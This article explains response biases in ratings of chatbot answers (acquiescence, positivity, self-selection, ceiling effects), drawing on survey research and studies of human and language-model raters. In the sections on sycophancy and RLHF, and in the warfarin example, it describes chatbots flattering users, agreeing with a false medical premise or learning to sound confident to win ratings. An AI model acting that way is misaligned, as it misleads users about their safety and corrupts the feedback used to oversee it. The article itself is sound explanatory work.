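# Response biases in Likert and thumbs-up ratings of chatbot answers

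## What a rating of a chatbot answer measures

A chatbot rating is a person's judgment of an answer from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, usually made within seconds of reading it. The person might click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, pick a number from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two answers. Companies use ratings to compare versions of a chatbot and to train new ones, and researchers use them to evaluate chatbots in experiments.

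A rating depends partly on the quality of the answer, but also on things like the wording of the form, the rater's temperament and the style of the prose. A response bias is a systematic influence that pushes ratings in a particular direction for reasons unrelated to what the rating is meant to measure.

### The instruments and the raters

A thumbs rating is an optional one-click verdict, up or down, on an answer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how the feature worked in ChatGPT in May 2023. Clicking either thumb opened a text box with checkboxes modelled on the slogan "helpful, honest, and harmless". Users who asked for a new answer could also mark it as better than, worse than, or the same as the old one. Other one-click reactions can also serve as ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat service that used a heart emoji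 as a yes-or-no signal for training.

A Likert item asks a rater to choose one of a few ordered categories in response to a statement or question. For example, a rater might respond to "This answer was useful" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for scales of agreement with a statement, but chatbot evaluators often use it for any short ordered scale, including an overall quality score.

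On a multi-attribute form, raters judge several aspects of an answer separately. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used both this kind of form and a single overall score. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each of ten faults, such as factual error, repetition and needless refusal, was present in the same answers. Refusals lowered the overall score most and factual errors lowered it much less, which nobody could have learned from the overall scores alone.

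In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one instead of rating each on a scale. Some comparisons also allow a tie.

Users who rate answers during ordinary use know what they wanted, but they rarely leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a programming chatbot for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to roughly 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, people often skip rating clarifying questions and react to the concrete answer that follows. They also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, while exchanging thanks and good wishes, so some are probably rating the whole conversation.

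Paid annotators rate every answer on their list, whether or not they care about it, and can follow detailed instructions, but they usually did not ask the question themselves. Experts can check content that users and crowdworkers cannot, but they cost much more and have biases of their own. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians evaluate medical answers from doctors and from GPT-3, an early language model. Three physicians who knew the source of each answer scored the AI's answers as less accurate and less complete than the doctors'. Among six others who did not know the source, the scores for AI and doctors did not differ significantly.

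### Construct, reliability and validity

A rating's construct is the property it is meant to measure. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe it as a latent property, which evaluators can't observe directly and have to infer from responses. For a chatbot answer, the construct might be correctness, usefulness, clarity or the user's satisfaction. When people click a thumb or give a 1-to-5 score without instructions, they choose the construct themselves. Nobody can therefore judge whether thumbs ratings are accurate until someone specifies the construct.

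Reliability is how consistent a measurement is, either when the same rater repeats it or across different raters. Validity is how well the measurement reflects the construct. Poor reliability limits validity. According to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), the highest correlation that two measures can show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a set of average ratings has a reliability of 0.8, even a perfectly reliable measure of the construct can correlate with it at no more than √0.8, or about 0.89.

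Reliable ratings are not necessarily valid. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer is fluent and confident, but wrongly states that the two drugs do not interact and that the usual dose is fine. Another opens with an admission of uncertainty, then explains correctly but a little clumsily that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and that the person should ask a pharmacist first. Of 100 lay readers who see both answers, 90 give the confident one a thumbs-up and 40 give the hesitant one a thumbs-up. A second group of 100 readers produces nearly the same counts. These ratings are very reliable and may be a valid measure of how convincing each answer sounds, but they rank the two answers in the wrong order for correctness.

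The counts are invented, but Shekar and colleagues ran a similar experiment. Four physicians first graded GPT-3's answers to real patients' questions. Then 96 lay people, unaware of the source, judged whether answers were valid. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of doctors' answers. The low-accuracy group included answers that most physicians had marked "maybe", so not every "valid" verdict on them was a mistake, but the share judged valid still fell by only eight points despite a large drop in accuracy.

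Hosking and colleagues also measured agreement. On a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1, their crowdworkers scored 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which counts as good agreement. In a further experiment with the same kind of form, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found when they checked carefully, and the gap was larger for answers in an assertive tone. Language models that act as raters can also agree with one another yet give flawed ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models rate social media comments, the models agreed well (0.758) on an item about violence, but the steps between the item's five categories were in the wrong order, which suggests that the models were not using the categories as a graded scale.

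Agreement is popular as evidence because it is easy to compute. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this leads researchers to treat evidence of reliability as evidence of validity. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the ratings, and *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) recommends more than one kind, such as checking whether the measurements look plausible and whether they correlate with other measures as theory predicts.

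Ratings are still useful for measuring satisfaction or readability, which depend on the reader's perception. Elangovan and colleagues consider ratings necessary for measuring that perception, but add that it can differ from performance. In an older experiment, people preferred a two-level computer menu although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Ratings can also help identify faults. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a ChatGPT update that flattered users, notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

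### The parts of a single rating

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = Q + H + F + E

- Q is the quality that this rater perceives in this answer, with respect to the construct.
- H is what the rater brings to every answer: strictness or generosity, a readiness to agree with statements, a preference for certain parts of the scale, expectations about the chatbot.
- F is the effect of features of the answer that are irrelevant to the construct.
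- E is noise.

Whether a feature belongs in F depends on what the rating is meant to measure. A confident tone is irrelevant to whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but it is part of Q if the rating is meant to measure how reassuring an answer is. Because Q is *perceived* quality, even an honest rating may not reflect whether an answer is correct. A reader who knows no pharmacology may believe the wrong answer is right.

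Statisticians have more careful versions of this sum. The many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol use, applies to ratings in ordered categories:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses category k over the category just below it. θ is the standing of the rated object on the construct, δ the difficulty of the item on the form, α the severity of the rater, and τ_k the threshold for category k. The terms add up on the log-odds scale because the step from 3 to 4 on a form need not equal the step from 4 to 5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier statistical work showing that treating such categories as equally spaced numbers distorts estimates, and that more data does not correct the distortion. The simple sum is adequate for keeping track of the parts.

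Noise is the easiest part of a rating to deal with. In research on recommendation systems that Elangovan and colleagues review, 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same items again after a short interval, and middling ratings were less stable than extreme ones. But noise raises ratings about as often as it lowers them, so averaging reduces it. The average of 100 independent ratings has a tenth as much noise as a single rating, but just as much response bias.

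Honest disagreement is a difference in Q between raters. A pharmacist may want the warfarin answer in one line, while a worried patient wants the reasons, so they can give the same answer different ratings even when both rate carefully. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates such differences of interpretation from lapses of attention. It also describes an effect of the form itself, which makes a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable pick one, so the recorded answer looks more decided than the rater was. The paper proposes letting raters tick every option they consider reasonable. Averaging would be a poor remedy for disagreement because it combines the ratings of two groups with opposite needs into one middling score.

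Researchers test for a bias by changing the suspected influence and holding everything else as steady as they can. Hosking and colleagues varied tone, using hidden instructions that made the models write more or less assertively. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied expectations by giving 162 people an inflated, deflated or accurate description of the model they were about to use. Before using it, people given the inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those given the deflated one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the description had made no difference to the quality of the work. People were rating the model as a whole, so the size of the effect on ratings of single answers is uncertain.

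### Biases that cancel and biases that do not

Most uses of ratings are comparisons: this answer against that one, the new version against the old. A bias that is equal for all the compared answers drops out when one rating is subtracted from another. A bias that varies with the answer does not. Here is the warfarin example again, with invented figures for a generous reader who has some idea that ibuprofen is risky:

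| Part of the rating | Confident, wrong answer | Hesitant, correct answer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived quality (Q) | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Generosity (H) | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Fluency and confidence (F) | +1.5 | −1.0 | +2.5 |
| Rating, leaving out noise | 4.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The reader's generosity inflates both ratings without changing their order. The reader's response to style reverses the order, even though this reader perceives the correct answer as much better. Adding ratings from a thousand similar readers would only increase certainty in the wrong order.

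Comparing the ratings of two answers cancels out response biases only under certain conditions. The raters of both answers must be equally strict, which is easiest to arrange by using the same people. The circumstances must also match. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differs a great deal between, for instance, romantic role-play and image generation, so two equally good chatbots with different mixes of users could end up with different approval rates. The effects of raters' expectations cancel when raters don't know which model wrote which answer, but may not when they can see that one answer came from a famous model. Finally, the scale must have room to show a difference between the answers, which is lost if generosity raises both ratings to 5.

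The parts must also be additive. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, explains this with test questions. When two models answer the same question, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. This fails if one model is strong at mathematics and the other at coding, because their order then depends on the question. A rater who is lenient only towards polished prose creates the same problem, because the leniency no longer applies equally to both answers.

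Statistical correction handles differences between raters better than biases they share. A Rasch model can estimate that one rater is stricter than another because both have judged the same answers. But if nearly all raters favour a confident tone, the basic model can't separate that preference from the answer's quality, so it counts the preference as quality. A bias that cancels out when answers are compared also still affects a rating read on its own. For example, an 80% approval rate includes the full effect of users' generosity.

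### Reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a score that predicts how well people will receive the answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call it a preference model in *Who's in Charge?* Developers train it on people's ratings or comparisons, and they need it because training a chatbot requires scores for far more answers than people could read.

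In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now combine this with other signals; OpenAI lists correctness and safety alongside whether users like the answer. The method can improve accuracy. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with other comparison data, to make GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than its predecessor. The chatbot learns from differences between scores, so it is unaffected if raters are equally generous to every answer, but a preference for confident prose can train it to sound confident.

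## Acquiescence, or agreeing with whatever the form states

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. A rater with this tendency is more likely than others to tick "agree" under "The answer was accurate", and also under "The answer contained mistakes". The psychologist Lee Cronbach wrote about this kind of bias in 1946 under the name "response sets", meaning habits or temporary dispositions that lead people to answer a test item differently than they would if the same content came in another form. According to Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, acquiescence operates mainly when people lack knowledge or are unsure of their answer. People who rate chatbots are often in that position, because they tend to ask about things they don't know.

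In *Survey Research*, a review of questionnaire methods, Krosnick (1999) puts the average effect of acquiescence at about 10%. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. When experimenters gave people no question and asked them to guess which answer the experimenter was imagining, they still chose "agree" much more often than "disagree".

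One explanation for acquiescence is politeness. Some people are agreeable by temperament, and some defer to a researcher who seems to believe the statement on the form. Krosnick puts more weight on "satisficing", or saving effort by settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Most people who read "The answer was accurate" first look for reasons to agree, such as a familiar term or a plausible dose, and may tire before they look for reasons to disagree. People making even less effort skip the evaluation and agree because it seems polite.

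The evidence mostly fits the low-effort account. Acquiescence is more common when questions are difficult, when people are tired and when they have been encouraged to guess. But it is no more common among people who find the topic unimportant, which is hard to explain if low motivation is the cause. Temperament also has some effect. A person's tendency to acquiesce correlates at 0.75 with their tendency a month later, but at only 0.35 after four years.

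Acquiescence belongs to H, but unlike plain generosity, it may not cancel out when ratings are compared, because it grows with uncertainty and so probably doesn't add the same amount to every rating. A home cook can judge whether a pasta recipe is right and has little reason to agree by default. The same person may agree that the warfarin answer "was accurate" because they can't tell whether it was. This would favour answers on the subjects that raters understand least.

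### Measuring acquiescence with opposite statements

Suppose a rater on a 1-to-5 agreement scale gives 4 to "The answer was accurate" and 3 to "The answer contained mistakes". The second statement is a reversed item, so agreeing with it counts against the answer. Subtracting its rating from 6 makes a higher number mean a more accurate answer, as it does for the first statement. The balanced accuracy score is the average of the two, (4 + (6 − 3)) / 2 = 3.5, compared with 4 from the first item alone.

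The agreement index is the average of the same two ratings, with neither reversed, minus the midpoint of the scale. Here it is (4 + 3) / 2 − 3 = 0.5. A positive index means the rater leaned towards agreeing.

Suppose q is how accurate the rater thinks the answer is and g is the rater's extra agreement. The first rating is then q + g, and the second is (6 − q) + g. Subtracting the second rating from 6 before averaging the two cancels g and leaves q. Averaging the raw ratings cancels q, and subtracting 3 from that average leaves g.

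| "Was accurate" | "Contained mistakes" | Balanced score | Agreement index | First minus second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The last column is not a valid measure of acquiescence, because a rater who strongly agrees with both statements scores zero on it and one who follows their content perfectly scores the maximum. An earlier audit of language models that filled in a psychological questionnaire used this measure, and also failed to reverse the models' answers to reversed items. It reported an acquiescence shift of +1.29 for GPT-5.4 mini. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrected both mistakes, which reduced the shift to +0.21 standard deviations.

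A single pair of ratings is weak evidence of acquiescence because "accurate" and "contained mistakes" are not exact opposites. An honest rater could give 4 and 3 to an answer that is right on the whole but gets one date wrong. The index becomes informative when it stays positive across many raters and several pairs of statements on different subjects. It does not measure generosity towards the chatbot. A generous rater raises the first rating and lowers the second, and the balanced score keeps the full effect of both changes.

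Asking one person to rate both a statement and its opposite can seem odd, so researchers often split the sample. Half the raters see the statement and half see its opposite. Acquiescence appears as a gap between the share who agree with the statement and the share who disagree with its opposite. In Krosnick's figures, these shares are 52% and 42%. If acquiescence raises agreement equally for both wordings, each figure is off by five points and the midpoint, 47%, is the better estimate.

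The size of the gap depends on who is answering. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) asked people to judge factual claims about American elections as true or false, with the wording of each claim reversed at random. The gap was about 12 percentage points on a low-quality online panel and 5 on a better one. People on the first panel who said they had postgraduate degrees seemed the most prone to acquiescence, but this pattern did not appear on the second. The researchers attribute the pattern to careless and fraudulent respondents, whom attention checks only partly removed. Companies that buy ratings from crowdworkers could face the same problem.

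### The hard case of the thumb

A thumbs-up icon on its own gives the rater no statement to agree with, and there is no opposite statement to show to a second group. Strict acquiescence therefore can't occur, so a high share of thumbs-up must have another cause.

Raters may favour the thumbs-up out of generosity towards the system or because of the order of the buttons. People reading a list of options tend to choose the first one that seems acceptable. Krosnick found this pattern in nearly all the studies of written rating scales that detected any effect of order. If the thumbs-up always comes first, it may gain a few clicks. The same habit can look like acquiescence on a Likert item that always lists "agree" first, and researchers can separate the two by reversing the order of the options for half the raters. Low effort may lead raters to agree with everything on a compulsory questionnaire,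 but it leads them to skip an optional thumbs rating.

Small changes to the form reintroduce acquiescence. Thumbs next to the words "Was this answer helpful?" answer a yes/no question, and such questions are also open to acquiescence. A text box with checkboxes, like the one ChatGPT showed in 2023 after users clicked a thumb, gives people statements to endorse. The checkboxes are also open to what Messick calls inclusiveness, a stable difference in how many items people mark on an open-ended list.

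Acquiescence can also count against the chatbot. On a checklist of faults, such as the one Hosking and colleagues used, raters who tend to say yes would report too many faults. The crowdworkers in that study reported too few factual errors, so acquiescence can't have been the main influence on those judgments.

Acquiescence is easy to confuse with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and with a rater's preference for answers that share the rater's own opinion. If a user writes, "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?", a sycophantic chatbot wrongly says yes. The user, pleased that it agrees, rates "The answer was accurate" 5. A user who also acquiesces will rate "The answer contained mistakes" higher than they otherwise would. Rewording the form changes the effect of acquiescence but not the chatbot's sycophancy, which is already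 in the text of the answer. To measure the rater's preference for agreement, a researcher has to change the opinion in the answer and keep the form the same.

### Balanced and item-specific questions

Cronbach (1950), as summarised by Messick, proposed changing the form of the test, giving clearer directions, or measuring the response set and correcting for it. Balanced wording takes the last approach, but its reversed items are harder to answer, because a satisfied rater has to disagree with a criticism to express approval. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) found lower reliability for statements about what doctors "rarely" do than for matching statements about what they "usually" do. They also object that balancing places a person who agrees with everything in the middle of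 the scale, as in the second row of the table above, although nobody knows whether that person belongs there.

A recommended alternative to agree/disagree statements is the item-specific question, which names a property and offers degrees of it. For example, "The answer was accurate" becomes "How accurate was the answer?", with categories from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate". Raters then have no statement to agree with. The change also removes an ambiguity, since a rater may disagree with "The answer was fairly accurate" because the answer was wrong or because it was perfect.

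Saris and colleagues compared agreement scales with item-specific questions in four experiments within the European Social Survey. The same people answered questions on the same subjects in more than one format, which let the researchers estimate how much of the variation in answers reflected people's opinions. In an experiment on immigration in 23 countries, that share was 76% to 77% for item-specific questions, compared with 48% to 51% for five-point agreement scales given at the same stage of the survey. In a second immigration experiment, the share for agreement scales fell from between 44% and 47% with five points to between 21% and 32% with eleven.

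These results don't show how much of the difference is due to acquiescence. The researchers say people may also have their own stable ways of interpreting "strongly agree", which would produce the same statistical pattern. In an experiment on working conditions, which used categories from "not at all true" to "very true", the poorer format was worse almost entirely because of noise.

One of their exceptions matters for ratings of accuracy. The item-specific version of a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients did very badly (21%), worse than one of the agreement versions (48%). The researchers suspect that people didn't know the answer. Similarly, better wording of the question about the warfarin answer can't give raters knowledge of pharmacology.

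Other comparisons are less favourable to item-specific questions. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) argues that little evidence shows they improve data quality. In a Swedish test, the SOM Institute (2023) got poorer data from agree-disagree questions but thought acquiescence an unlikely cause. In a 2022 review in *Research in Social and Administrative Pharmacy*, three studies found higher validity for item-specific questions, six found no consistent difference and none favoured agree-disagree questions. For reliability, five studies favoured item-specific questions, two favoured agree-disagree questions and two found no difference.

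The balance of evidence still favours item-specific questions. Their main drawback is that each question needs its own set of answer categories, which is a burden in a survey of a hundred items but hardly one in a chatbot form with three. However, a company that has asked the same agreement question for years could not compare its new ratings with its old ones if it switched. Another option, which Cruz and colleagues recommend for factual beliefs, is to print both statements and ask which is more likely to be true.

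Acquiescence can make correlations misleading if researchers keep the agreement format. If a form asks for agreement with "The answer was accurate" and "I trust this chatbot", people who agree readily will score high on both, and the two will seem more closely related than they are. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) ran 160 tests of such relationships in political surveys and found that acquiescence could badly distort their size and even reverse their sign. The corrected results depended on which remedy the researchers chose.

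Few studies have directly measured acquiescence in people's ratings of chatbot answers. The 10% figure comes from surveys and psychological questionnaires, and the rate could be higher or lower for chatbots. Quick ratings of difficult material should encourage acquiescence, but a user who asked the question usually knows whether the answer helped, and has no interviewer to be polite to. A simple experiment could measure the effect by showing everyone the same answers and randomising whether the form says "accurate" or "inaccurate".

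### Language models as raters

Researchers have tested language models for acquiescence more directly, though mostly on questionnaires and classification tasks rather than ratings of chatbot answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. A neutral version asked whether a clause was "valid" or "void", and others asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" In English, the yes/no wording increased the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also leaned towards "no" when Braun asked whether they *disagreed*, where "no" means agreeing, so they favoured the word itself rather than agreement, as acquiescence would require. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

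*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models' personality profiles on ordinary and reversed questionnaire items, and concluded that response bias explained the models' apparent consistency better than any underlying trait. Trouble with negation probably wasn't the cause, because the pattern hardly changed when the researchers left out reversed items containing it.

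A model can approve too much without acquiescing. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The paper calls this "agreeableness bias", but leniency or a failure to spot errors would produce the same results. Asking the models whether the feedback was *invalid* would help to distinguish acquiescence from these other causes. A statistical correction based on a small set of human judgments addressed the resulting overestimates of quality, reducing the largest estimation error to 1.2%.

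Reversed items can also expose faults other than acquiescence. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had five models rate conversations between older adults and a robot. The models' ratings of enjoyment and satisfaction tracked people's own ratings to varying degrees, but their ratings on the reversed item, "it felt strange talking to the robot", correlated negatively with people's (−0.44 to −0.67). In a small live trial with four people, the participants gave strangeness an average of 3.5 out of 5 and the model gave it 1.25. An acquiescent rater would instead have agreed too readily that the conversation was strange. The researchers think the models wrongly treated engagement as a sign of comfort.

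## Positivity and ceiling effects

Balanced wording cancels acquiescence but not positivity bias, which is the tendency to rate an answer higher than one's own judgment of it warrants. For example, a rater who privately thinks an answer deserves a 3 might click 4. A ceiling effect is a loss of information that occurs when many answers receive the top rating. If a good answer and a superb one both get 5 out of 5, the ratings can't show which is better.

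Positivity bias and ceiling effects can occur separately, though people often treat them as one problem because both produce high averages. Raters who add a point to every score turn 2s into 3s and 3s into 4s, which raises the average but preserves the differences between scores. Strict raters who test whether chatbots can add two-digit numbers will give nearly all of them full marks, which are deserved but hide any differences between the chatbots.

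### Reasons for generosity

Politeness may be one cause of positive ratings. People give kinder answers about an interviewer when the interviewer asks the question than when a third party does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people treat computers the same way. Thirty people did a task on a text-based computer and then evaluated that computer on the same machine, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine gave higher and more uniform ratings than the others. A second study of 30 people found the same with voice-based computers.

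*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people, without the paper questionnaire. The computer taught them 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, told everyone they had answered eight of the 12 questions correctly, and praised its own teaching. In the original experiment, people who answered on the same computer scored 5.6 on an index of positive ratings, and those who used a different one scored 4.5. In the repeat, both groups scored 5.7.

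The original had only about ten people in each group, so the newer result deserves more weight. Heyselaar suggests that people are polite to technology while it is new to them. Alternatively, people may now assume that computers share data, and so may have been equally polite on both machines. Neither experiment used a modern chatbot, which talks much more like a person but rarely praises its own answer before asking for a rating.

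A chatbot can also raise the ratings it collects for other things, such as videos. In a field experiment at a German university, students who rated course videos through a human-like chatbot gave them an average of 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.79 from students who used an ordinary form. Only 68 students took part, but in a larger experiment, 1,112 people rated the same short film on a 10-star scale. The average was 4.64 with a form, 5.03 with a simple chatbot and 5.16 with a more human-like one. Enjoyment of the chat seemed to explain most of the first increase, and a sense of someone's presence the second. Taking emotional language out of the chatbot's messages did not remove the effect. A chatbot that asks "How did I do?" during a conversation may therefore get higher ratings than a separate form would.

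High ratings do not always match what people choose. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) compared AI interviews with a standard survey. People rated the interview at least as highly as the survey on most qualities, and a large majority said it captured their views much better, but many preferred the survey for the next round. Politeness could explain the mismatch, but people could also find an interview engaging and still prefer a survey because it takes less effort.

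Online marketplaces are well known for inflated ratings, but they are a weak guide to chatbot ratings. Buyers and sellers who rate each other may trade good marks, which is a clear case of positivity bias, but a chatbot does not rate the user in return. Marketplace ratings are also inflated for reasons other than positivity bias. Sellers pay for fake reviews, which by some estimates make up 5% to 15% of the total and do not reflect honest judgments. Reviewers also adjust to the ratings already on display, whereas users giving a private thumbs rating have no public score to follow.

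### Self-selection among people who click

Approval can be high even if no rater is generous, because most people never click. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 80% of its users and every click is honest. If satisfied users click a thumb 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 3% of the time, only 57% of the ratings will be thumbs-up. If the rates are reversed, 92% will be.

The evidence is mixed on whether satisfied or dissatisfied users rate answers more often. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that dissatisfied users do, and cite a commercial system in which 34% of ratings were positive although they estimated its true quality at 83%. Negative feedback is also more common than positive feedback in users' messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that negative feedback was common in the later turns of conversations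 and positive feedback rare. In *Reading Between the Lines*, about 7% of programmers' turns expressed negative sentiment and 1% positive. Dissatisfied users have more reason to write again than satisfied users, who can leave.

Sharma and colleagues analysed about 560,000 thumbs ratings of Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, and 79.8% were thumbs-up. That share could be high because the answers were good, because raters were generous, or because satisfied users were more likely to click. The mix of raters can also change over time. For example, as models improve, fewer people may click to report basic failures.

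Experiments can measure self-selection and politeness separately. To measure self-selection, a company can ask a random sample of users for ratings, get nearly all of them to respond, and compare their ratings with those volunteers leave. To measure politeness, it can randomise whether the chatbot or an independent researcher asks for the rating. If both groups respond at about the same high rate, self-selection can't explain a difference in their ratings.

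Morandi and Viswanathan propose a statistical correction for self-selection. It groups conversations by topic, estimates approval within each topic, and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. They tested it by simulating thumbs ratings on a public set of answers that GPT-4 had already scored. The raw approval rate was off from the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points, compared with 4 to 13 for the best version of the correction.

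That version needed rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. Without these, the error was 22 to 33 points, because very different situations can produce the same counts. In the example above, 57% approval would also fit a chatbot that satisfies 57% of its users, if all users were equally likely to click. Even a perfect correction would only recover the approval rate the chatbot would get if everyone rated it, which would still include any generosity in the ratings.

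### The cost of a ceiling

Suppose the quality that users perceive in a chatbot's answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and a user clicks thumbs-up whenever perceived quality is above zero. The share of thumbs-up is then Φ(μ), where μ is the chatbot's average quality and Φ(μ) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below μ. To compare two chatbots with thumbs-up shares p₁ and p₂, a researcher needs about this many ratings of each:

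n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In every row of this table, the real difference in average quality is 0.5:

| Average quality | Thumbs-up | Visible gap | Ratings needed per chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0.5 | 50% and 69% | 19 points | about 100 |
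| 1.5 and 2.0 | 93% and 98% | 4 points | about 340 |
| 2.5 and 3.0 | 99.4% and 99.9% | 0.5 points | about 2,500 |

Ratings become less noisy near the top of the scale, but the visible gap between chatbots shrinks faster, so detecting it takes more ratings. If researchers could observe perceived quality directly, about 63 ratings per chatbot would be enough in every row. When thumbs ratings are optional, collecting enough of them requires many more answers. If users rate 0.6% of answers, as the programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* did, 100 ratings require about 17,000 answers and 340 require about 57,000.

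Positivity can create this ceiling. If every user adds 1.5 to their honest judgment, two chatbots with averages of 0 and 0.5 move from the first row to the second. Although users are equally generous to both chatbots, their generosity no longer cancels out when the two are compared, and it hides most of the difference.

A ceiling can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. If a chatbot's quality rose from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations in one year and from 1.5 to 2.0 in a later year, its approval would rise by 19 percentage points the first time and 4 the second. Converting the percentages back to positions on the bell curve would show equal improvements. The conversion works only if quality follows that curve, and it does not reduce the number of ratings needed.

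### Restriction of range

Ceiling effects also weaken correlations, because a correlation shrinks when one of the two variables hardly varies in the sample. Statisticians call this restriction of range. For example, if every answer has perfect spelling, spelling can't explain why people find some answers more helpful than others, even if they would strongly dislike a misspelled one.

Two older datasets from the chip company NVIDIA provide an example. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), annotators scored about 37,000 answers from a single model on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators used the same scales to score about 21,000 answers, most of them from stronger models.

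| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average coherence | 3.30 | 3.63 |
| Standard deviation of coherence | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation of helpfulness | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Correlation of coherence with helpfulness | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of correctness with helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The researchers attribute the weaker correlation between coherence and helpfulness to nearly all the newer answers being coherent, which left correctness to decide how helpful an answer was. The slopes support this explanation over the idea that people cared less about coherence. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation of helpfulness and dividing by that of coherence shows that an extra point of coherence went with 0.81 more points of helpfulness in the first dataset and 0.97 in the second. The slope did not fall, but the answers differed less in coherence and more in other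 ways. The comparison is loose because the prompts and the rating procedure also changed between the datasets.

Generous rating probably explains little of the high coherence scores, since the same annotators gave the same answers an average of only 2.87 for helpfulness. Their chance-corrected agreement on coherence was still poor, at 0.43, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. The ceiling may partly explain this, because when most answers deserve a 4, raters have few real differences to agree on, and small lapses lower the agreement score sharply.

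### Recent ratings from people

People often rate chatbots highly but below the top of the scale. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users from technology-focused online communities in late 2025. On a five-point satisfaction scale, Claude averaged 3.80, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78. Only 27.3% of ChatGPT's users, 24.4% of Claude's and 17.5% of DeepSeek's chose the top category.

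The researchers could not rule out that the scale had hidden differences between the three chatbots, but a ceiling is an unlikely cause. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT gave it 4.16, while those who had started with another gave it 2.82, so the scale had room to show large differences. Small samples are a more likely problem, because with 139 ChatGPT users and 45 Claude users, the survey could reliably detect only gaps of about half a point or more. The survey also asked about whole products, and people who are fairly satisfied with a product may still give most of its individual answers a thumbs-up.

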